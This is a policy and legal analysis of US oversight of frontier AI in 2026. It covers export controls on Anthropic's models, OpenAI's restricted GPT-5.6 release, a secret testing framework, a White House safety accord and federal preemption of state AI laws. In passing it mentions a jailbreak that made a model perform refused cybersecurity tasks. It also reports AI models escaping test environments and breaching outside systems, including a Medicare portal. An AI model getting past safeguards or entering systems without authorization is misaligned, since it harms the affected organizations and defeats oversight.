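Whether a company needs permission depends on what happens if it refuses testing and whether the government can say no to a release. Public criteria and appeals don't change that, but they help a company predict a decision and fight a bad one. A de facto license can be worse than a formal one in these respects. A drug company that the FDA turns down gets reasons and can go to court, whereas a company that gives in to an official's phone call has no decision to challenge.

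### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying capabilities. Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organizations could use Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, says the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

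The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also pointed out that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. In an open letter, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point about Fable's capabilities.

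One anonymous official told Politico that the controls were a last resort, used only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Another, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that Fable should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable down voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

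The officials' account makes it harder to call the government's requests voluntary, because they say that after the company declined, they used a legal power to get what they had asked for. Their security concern may still have been sound. They have not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic maintains.

The government lifted the controls in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress." He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

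Lutnick announced, "A license is no longer required," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce had therefore imposed a license requirement in the ordinary legal sense. It formally covered only foreign users, but in practice it also cut off Americans.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos to approved American organizations. It also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Trump's order had made such access voluntary at the start of June, and by the end of the month Anthropic had promised it as part of a settlement to get its products back on the market.

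### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

Two weeks after the shutdown, the National Cyber Director's office and OSTP asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been previewing the model to officials for a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

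Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the customers only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. They also reported that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and the government gave feedback. That process gave officials a veto unless OpenAI felt free to ignore the feedback.

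CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that it would release the model to the public two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given it the "green light." A White House official rejected the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies."

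Altman described the talks more warmly after they ended. On July 9 he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a collaborative exchange with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials, but he did not specify them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

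The public got the model 13 days after the first partners did. OpenAI had scheduled two more weeks of human attempts to break the model's safeguards in the same period, so the staged release may have delayed public access by less than 13 days. The sequence also resembled the one in order 14409, with about a month of government previews followed by a release to selected partners and then to the public. Officials used this sequence five weeks before they finished the framework.

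### Applying the tests

| Test | Order 14409 as written | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | None stated | Both models went offline for all users | Unknown, because OpenAI agreed |
| Who could say no | Only the company | The Commerce Department | Formally only OpenAI; officials reviewed each early customer |
| Public criteria | No; the threshold is classified | No | No |
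| Appeal | None | No clear route; Anthropic negotiated in private | None |
| Closest category | Voluntary standard with secret criteria | License | De facto license |

Only OpenAI's case is open to reasonable dispute. The White House is right that no law stopped the company from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Adam Conner answers in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, that Commerce had just shown what happens to a company that refuses. He considers it "certain" that OpenAI took note.

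OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it had another reason to cooperate, since it wanted a say in the framework officials were still writing. But its own explanation supports Conner. OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks," which suggests it did not feel free to launch more broadly without accepting them.

Other critics reached the same conclusion in June. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball called the regime "informal" and said it had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state. Both object to what officials can do to a company that turns down a request, and neither considers the order itself a license.

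Some of these critics still want the government to vet models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order created the structure for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It would accept a real license with published rules. Thierer, the R Street critic of the signed order, seems to want no licensing, with or without published rules.

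The Atlantic Council article proposes limiting emergency orders by requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days. The 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models came back after 19 days, but the written finding might have, since it would have given the company something specific to contest. Anthropic had few good options in court because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act in 2018, which leaves a company fewer grounds to sue than it would have against an ordinary regulation.

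Both episodes ended before August, and neither company appears to have disclosed how the finished framework was applied to a later model. Outsiders therefore know very little about the framework itself, and the label "de facto license" fits the events of June and July better than it fits the framework. If a company declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

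### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Three sources told Axios that officials did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

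Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at those meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art." If the report is accurate, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order set the threshold by cyber capabilities alone, whereas "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, for example. The order also made no exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

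That exception is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model. This may be why officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models, as Mitchell reported the next day.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The order suggests some reasons. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry American agencies most. Companies might also share less about unreleased models if they expected the details to become public. The Atlantic Council article criticizes the process but acknowledges that some technical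 details may have to stay classified.

These are good reasons to protect the tests, but they do not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The government could publish who runs a review, how long it lasts, what happens after a bad result and how a company can object, without disclosing any test questions. Officials apparently saw some value in publicity, because they told companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

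People in the industry told Semafor that secrecy may also keep companies out of a voluntary program, because those that officials did not brief do not know what they would be joining. The largest developers, meanwhile, know the rules and can plan their releases around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger federal rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Nolan (2026) reported that criticism alongside Thierer's complaint that the administration was building something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's system. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants the work done "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned."

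Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the list of participating companies and the government's legal basis for the reviews. Allen (2026) wrote for the group, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was "now choosing which companies can release their products." The events of June make that a reasonable fear, but the public record does not show that the framework gives officials this power.

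The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. More than two months after its completion, he could not establish which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The only amendment that officials have reportedly discussed is a possible extension to open-weight models.

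### CAISI's agreements and its independence

CAISI had been testing models under agreements with developers long before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. Commerce announced more agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

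These agreements come closer to a voluntary standard than anything else in this area. CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, whatever it finds, but it belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export controls. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing if they think test results could lead to restrictions. It proposes having CAISI conduct the safety reviews and letting the bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding.

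Order 14409 does not mention CAISI and gives the leading roles to other agencies. Three weeks after the order, officials still turned to CAISI to test GPT-5.6, as it had the agreements and the experience.

The center is small for this job. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, reports these details.

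By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. In the November story, two former government officials said CAISSI officials had been informally asked to report to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the arrangement.

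CAISI has never had the legal independence of a body such as the Federal Reserve, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of Commerce. Lutnick could already direct its staff, and the president could direct Lutnick. Some people see an advantage in having the center report to the White House, since being closer to Trump might bring it more attention and money. The change could also reduce the confusion of the spring, when several agencies competed to run the tests.

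Critics worry that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Officials could also press for findings that justify restrictions on a company the administration dislikes. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the testers report to them, the officials who decide whether to hold back a model will also supervise the people who produce the evidence. Publishing the test results would let outsiders check that evidence, as they can with the government's car crash tests.

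## The industry accord and the White House task force

Trump asked the industry for public promises, while officials kept the testing framework private. On September 29, 2026, he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders at a White House lunch to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Six companies signed a safety accord with him that day, and a few hours after the lunch he signed the order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). In early October he announced a task force whose jobs include carrying out the accord.

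### The new name and its definition

The order covers agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old term. Trump had tried out the name a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation.

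For now, SI has the definition Congress gave AI in 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by humans, so it includes a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a frontier model.

Kratsios had until November 28 to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new definition could change which systems fall under every law and policy that refers to the 2020 text. If Congress only rewords the definition and it still covers the same systems, nothing of substance changes.

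"Super intelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers mostly use it for a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A definition like that would leave out credit-scoring software and most other programs that the law now covers. If Congress passed a law displacing state rules on SI, which ones survived would also depend partly on the definition.

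The two meanings are easy to confuse. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told readers that "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI in general.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

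The companies promised four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely their behavior matches what the developer intends) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
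2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but committed to the four layers whether or not a law requires them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes this passage.

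The promise about hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Mascellino noted that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

### A pledge, a contract and a rule

A pledge is a public statement of what someone intends to do, and normally nobody can sue over a broken one. In a contract, each side gives something in return for the other's promise, and either side can sue if the other fails to deliver. A rule comes from a statute or regulation. It binds companies even if they never agreed to it, and an agency or court can punish them for breaking it.

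The accord is a pledge, which webindia123 describes as a voluntary commitment to self-regulation, although the same article says it "mandates" the board committee. Anthropic's June deal to get its models back on the market was closer to a contract, since the company promised early access and other cooperation and the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. The White House could turn the accord into a contract by making the four layers a condition of selling AI to the government, as it did with ideological neutrality in 2025.

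It is easier to take legal action against a company for falsely claiming to have kept the pledge than for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted a formal order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. An AI company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would run a similar risk. It could also face claims from investors. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company already have public shareholders, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

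| Pledge | Who could tell that a company broke it? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous capabilities | Its own staff; outsiders only after a leak or an accident | No penalty under the accord |
| Keep models out of other people's systems | The company, and the victim if it notices | Possibly a lawsuit under existing law |
| Have an internal team check the controls | Its own staff | No penalty under the accord |
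| Use an independent outside auditor | Insiders, unless the company names its auditor | No penalty for having none; perhaps an FTC case for lying about it |
| Set up an independent board committee | Directors, and investors if the company discloses its committees | Pressure from shareholders who have enough votes |
| Meet regularly to set standards | The other signers | Embarrassment |

Under the terms that Mascellino and webindia123 describe, the auditors report to the board, and no company has to publish their findings or send them to the government, so most of the evidence stays inside the company. The terms also don't specify who counts as an independent auditor, how often audits take place, or what would make a company fail one.

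The fourth layer could still help. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (mentioned in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the staff who gave such warnings also reported to independent directors, executives would find it harder to ignore the warnings. But this only works if directors have some independence from the chief executive, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

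The accord lacks some of the safeguards that support financial audits. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors at each listed American company has overseen its outside auditor, much as the accord proposes. But the Act also set up a board that inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Accountants also work from detailed standards, while AI auditors have no comparable agreement on what a well-controlled model looks like, so two honest auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

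### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to "a constitution," Basu reported, though unlike a constitution, the accord cannot be enforced.

A promise can create a moral duty even when breaking it carries no penalty. People keep their word partly out of that duty and partly because others will trust them less if they don't. Customers might leave a company that abandoned the accord, and employees might quit or talk to reporters. These reactions depend on somebody finding out. The companies said they wanted to give the public confidence in the technology, but the public will not see the audits unless the companies choose to publish them.

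The president could also punish a company informally. In June, officials put export controls on Anthropic after it turned down their requests, and a company that openly withdrew from a document Trump had signed might expect similar treatment. That threat would discourage companies from leaving the accord, but it would not deter a company that stayed in and did the work badly. Officials could also punish a company they disliked and overlook the same conduct at another.

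Biden had already tried voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to put their models through internal and external security testing before release. Nvidia joined that September, so xAI is the only signer of Trump's accord that had not made the earlier promises. Critics in 2023 called the commitments a first step. The Center for Democracy and Technology wanted "enforceable accountability measures," and Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said voluntary commitments were not enough for Big Tech, as Common Dreams reported. Three years later, outside assessment was still voluntary, though Trump's accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by asking for continuing audits and a board committee to receive them.

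### Clayton's task force

On September 29, Trump was "very close" to naming a new AI czar, according to a Deadline report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). David Sacks had left that job in March, though Trump still listened to him. By October 4, Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

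The members come from different sides of the spring dispute. Bessent had helped revive the order on testing, while some of Vance's staff had reportedly been receptive to the campaign against it. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which had wanted to run the tests themselves. He also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company audits, so he knows the system the accord resembles.

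Choosing an intelligence chief has a drawback because intelligence officials are used to working in secret, and the accord's main weakness is that outsiders can't see whether companies keep it. Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, had warned in August against having the work "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

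The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day window for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the window closes on February 12, 2027, so in early December the task force was less than halfway through. Besides asking PCAST for a report on AI risks, it took on four jobs:

- carrying out the accord
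- writing a protocol for AI labs to report breaches
- setting up a committee of the Justice Department and the FTC
- working on infrastructure and jobs

In its first job, the task force could fill gaps in the one-page text by proposing a date for the first audits, a test of independence for auditors and a short public summary of each audit. These proposals would not bind the companies, because a task force has no regulatory power of its own. Its members have only the powers of their offices, and the Director of National Intelligence cannot regulate private AI developers.

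A reporting protocol would help with the pledge on hacking, since victims may not know they were hacked. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A protocol with a deadline of a few days would have made that delay a clear violation. The protocol would still depend on the company noticing the breach and choosing to report it, unless Congress made reporting compulsory.

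The committee could matter for enforcement as well as for the companies' meetings. The FTC can already act on deceptive claims about audits. Both agencies also enforce antitrust law, which limits what competitors can agree on. Six rivals can usually agree on a common safety standard without antitrust trouble, but an agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Before the September meeting, some technology leaders had suggested slowing frontier development, so companies have good reason to want advice on what the law allows.

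### Cooperation or regulation

On the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There are practical arguments for this approach. Without a statute, Trump could not have ordered private developers to accept outside audits. The people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them. They can also revise a standard at their next meeting, while an agency might need a year or more to amend a regulation.

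Supporters can also point to the range of people who signed. Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, while Musk and Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed the May draft of the testing order. Zuckerberg called the result "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). But when every company has to agree, the most reluctant one can limit the terms to what it will accept.

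The participants already disagree about what comes next. Amodei, too, called the accord only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu read this as a claim that the job was done. The sentence about future laws is compatible with both men's positions.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks most of the work remains to be done. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The reported terms support him, since each company designs its own controls and can pick a lenient auditor. *The empty national AI policy framework*, his criticism of an earlier White House plan, had made the broader argument that "power does not regulate itself." He writes for the Brookings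 Institution, which takes donations from Google and Meta, so his criticism does not favor his publisher's donors.

Competition makes his objection stronger. A thorough audit costs money and may delay a release. If outsiders can't tell it from a superficial one, a careless company gets the same credit for less work, and even a company that signed in good faith will feel pressure to do less thorough audits. A rule would hold every company to the same minimum, including those that never signed, so a careful developer may prefer a rule to a pledge.

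Critics of self-regulation may still accept what the companies offer. In June, AI executives proposed to the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, that governments and companies share some oversight through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Congress could do the same with the accord by writing the four layers into law and giving an agency the power to inspect the audits.

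Even without a law, the White House could also have asked each company to name its auditor and publish a summary of the findings, or to send the full reports to the Commerce Department's testing center. A company could have refused, but it would have had to explain why. The task force can still make both requests before its February deadline.

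## When federal law overrides state law

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors, which the signers of September's accord only promised to do. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, but he cannot revoke a state law, which stays in force until the state repeals it, a court finds that it violates the Constitution, or federal law preempts it. Federal law preempts a state law when a valid federal statute, or a regulation made under one, displaces it.

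### The Supremacy Clause and three kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." Judges in every state have to follow these over their own state's law. The clause determines which law a judge applies when a state law conflicts with a valid federal one, but it doesn't add to the federal government's powers. Anyone who wants to displace a state law therefore has to point to a federal law that does so.

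In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law overrides state law. The federal law on medical devices, for example, bars state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued under New York law after an FDA-approved balloon catheter burst while a doctor was opening his artery. The Supreme Court held that the clause blocked the suit, because a verdict for the patient would in effect have added a state safety requirement.

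Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left the states no room. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime for immigrants to break federal registration rules. The provision was preempted even though it matched the federal duty, because Congress had occupied the whole field of registering foreigners.

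Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) involved obstruction. Alexis Geier, injured in a 1987 Honda, argued that local law had required a driver's airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking any federal rule. But the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints while it phased in new ones, and five justices concluded that a duty to install airbags would defeat that plan.

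The obstruction test gives judges the most freedom, since they have to decide what Congress was trying to do. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch said in 2020 that the Court should abandon it. Courts also presume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers, which include public safety, unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress," a rule the Supreme Court stated in 1947. The Court has since dropped this presumption for statutes with an express preemption clause, but Congress has not written such a clause for AI safety.

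### When an agency can preempt

The airbag rule in *Geier* was a regulation. Regulations can displace state law just as statutes can, as long as Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has lost twice on that condition. In the early 1980s it wanted telephone companies to write off their equipment faster, and it told state regulators to use the same method when they set local rates. Faster write-offs meant higher charges in the short run, and the states objected. The FCC answered that the states' methods would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court sided with the states because Congress had denied the FCC authority over local telephone rates. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, so the FCC's policy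 reasons could not justify overriding the states.

The second case was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in an order released in January 2018 and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. To justify the repeal, the FCC had moved broadband into a legal category over which it had little power, which meant giving up the authority it needed to override the states. California's net neutrality law later survived a legal challenge.

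An agency with power over a subject can sometimes preempt state law by deciding that companies should stay free of rules, much as the Transportation Department protected carmakers' choice of restraints. Under *Mozilla*, however, an agency cannot disclaim the power to regulate and then use that same power to preempt state law. An administration that wants neither federal nor state rules on AI therefore needs a statute that either gives an agency authority over AI or displaces the state laws directly.

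Both cases bear on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, in which he looked to the FCC and the FTC for grounds to preempt them. He asked the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs," as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues explained in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025).

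Congress gave the FCC its powers to regulate telephones, broadcasting and cable, so the FCC would have to show that those powers cover AI developers. The FTC has a stronger claim to authority over them because it can police deception in most industries. But a policy statement does not have the legal force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to an FDA announcement that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

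### Why an order cannot do it alone

The argument that a president cannot void a state law by executive order has four premises:

1. Under the Supremacy Clause, only federal law can displace a valid state law.
2. An executive order has the force of federal law only when the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the office.
3. The Constitution gives the power to regulate commerce among the states to Congress.
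4. Congress has passed no statute that lets the president set aside state laws on AI.

An executive order declaring a state AI law void would therefore not invalidate it. The state could keep enforcing the law, and a company that relied on the order could still owe the penalty.

The first two premises are settled law, but an executive order that rests on some legal power can still override state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), a postal union in Virginia had printed a list of nonmembers and called them "scabs." Three of them won libel damages under state law. The Supreme Court threw out the awards because an order by President Nixon on federal labor relations protected the union's speech. That order governed the federal government's own workforce, and Congress had given the president authority over those workers. No statute gives the president comparable authority over private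 AI developers.

A president could look for the missing authority in older statutes. The Defense Production Act shields companies from liability for acts that result from obeying an order made under it. If officials validly ordered a developer to do something that a state prohibited, the developer would have a defense against the state's penalty. Export controls could work similarly. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, no state could have required the company to serve foreign users despite the restriction. These powers apply to specific acts by specific companies, and canceling a state's whole reporting system would go much further. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has expected clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch uses an old statute to settle a question of great economic and political importance.

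The best reply comes from foreign affairs, where presidents have more power of their own. California once required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary international commission. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with that policy, even though no statute or treaty displaced the law. The AI dispute is similar in some ways, since California's AI law also requires disclosure and Trump also prefers voluntary cooperation.

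But *Garamendi* depended on agreements with other governments and on a long practice of presidents settling their citizens' claims abroad. Five years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Court refused to extend that power. President George W. Bush had sent a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, and the justices held that the memorandum did not bind Texas. They described the earlier cases as covering a "narrow set of circumstances."

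An agreement with another government on testing frontier models would give a president a better case for displacing state laws than competition with China does, but only for laws that interfered with the agreement. If a president could displace any state law that slowed an industry with foreign rivals, few business regulations would be safe.

Congress's record on the issue doesn't help the president either. Klapper and colleagues note that Republican attempts to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to larger bills failed in 2025. In the steel case, Congress's earlier refusal to authorize seizures counted against Truman. A failed bill is weaker evidence than a contrary statute, but it makes it hard to claim that Congress quietly approves.

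### California's law as a test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same general threshold as in Biden's order, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies have to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
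- publish a report on each new frontier model that summarizes the risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group.

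California can penalize a company for breaking the commitments it writes into its own framework. If a signer of the White House accord put the promised outside audit into its framework and then skipped it, the state could sue. The reporting duty covers a limited list of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June probably would not have qualified.

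**Express preemption.** No federal statute has a clause that bars states from regulating the safety of frontier models. The 2020 law that defines AI mainly organizes federal research. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act displaces some state law, but it protects online services from liability for what other people post, whereas California penalizes developers for their own missing or false reports.

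**Field preemption.** Federal agencies regulate parts of AI, such as exports, deceptive advertising and their own purchases. These rules fall far short of the complete system that Congress built for registering foreigners. Order 14409 can't fill the gap because it is not a statute and its testing is voluntary. The administration's best argument would be that models that can attack foreign networks are a matter of national security, a field the federal government dominates. But SB 53 doesn't tell federal agencies how to use AI, and it excludes their lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

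Conflict preemption could arise if federal officials classified a test result that California required a developer to summarize, because the developer could not comply with both requirements. SB 53 avoids most such conflicts by letting companies redact information when necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law.

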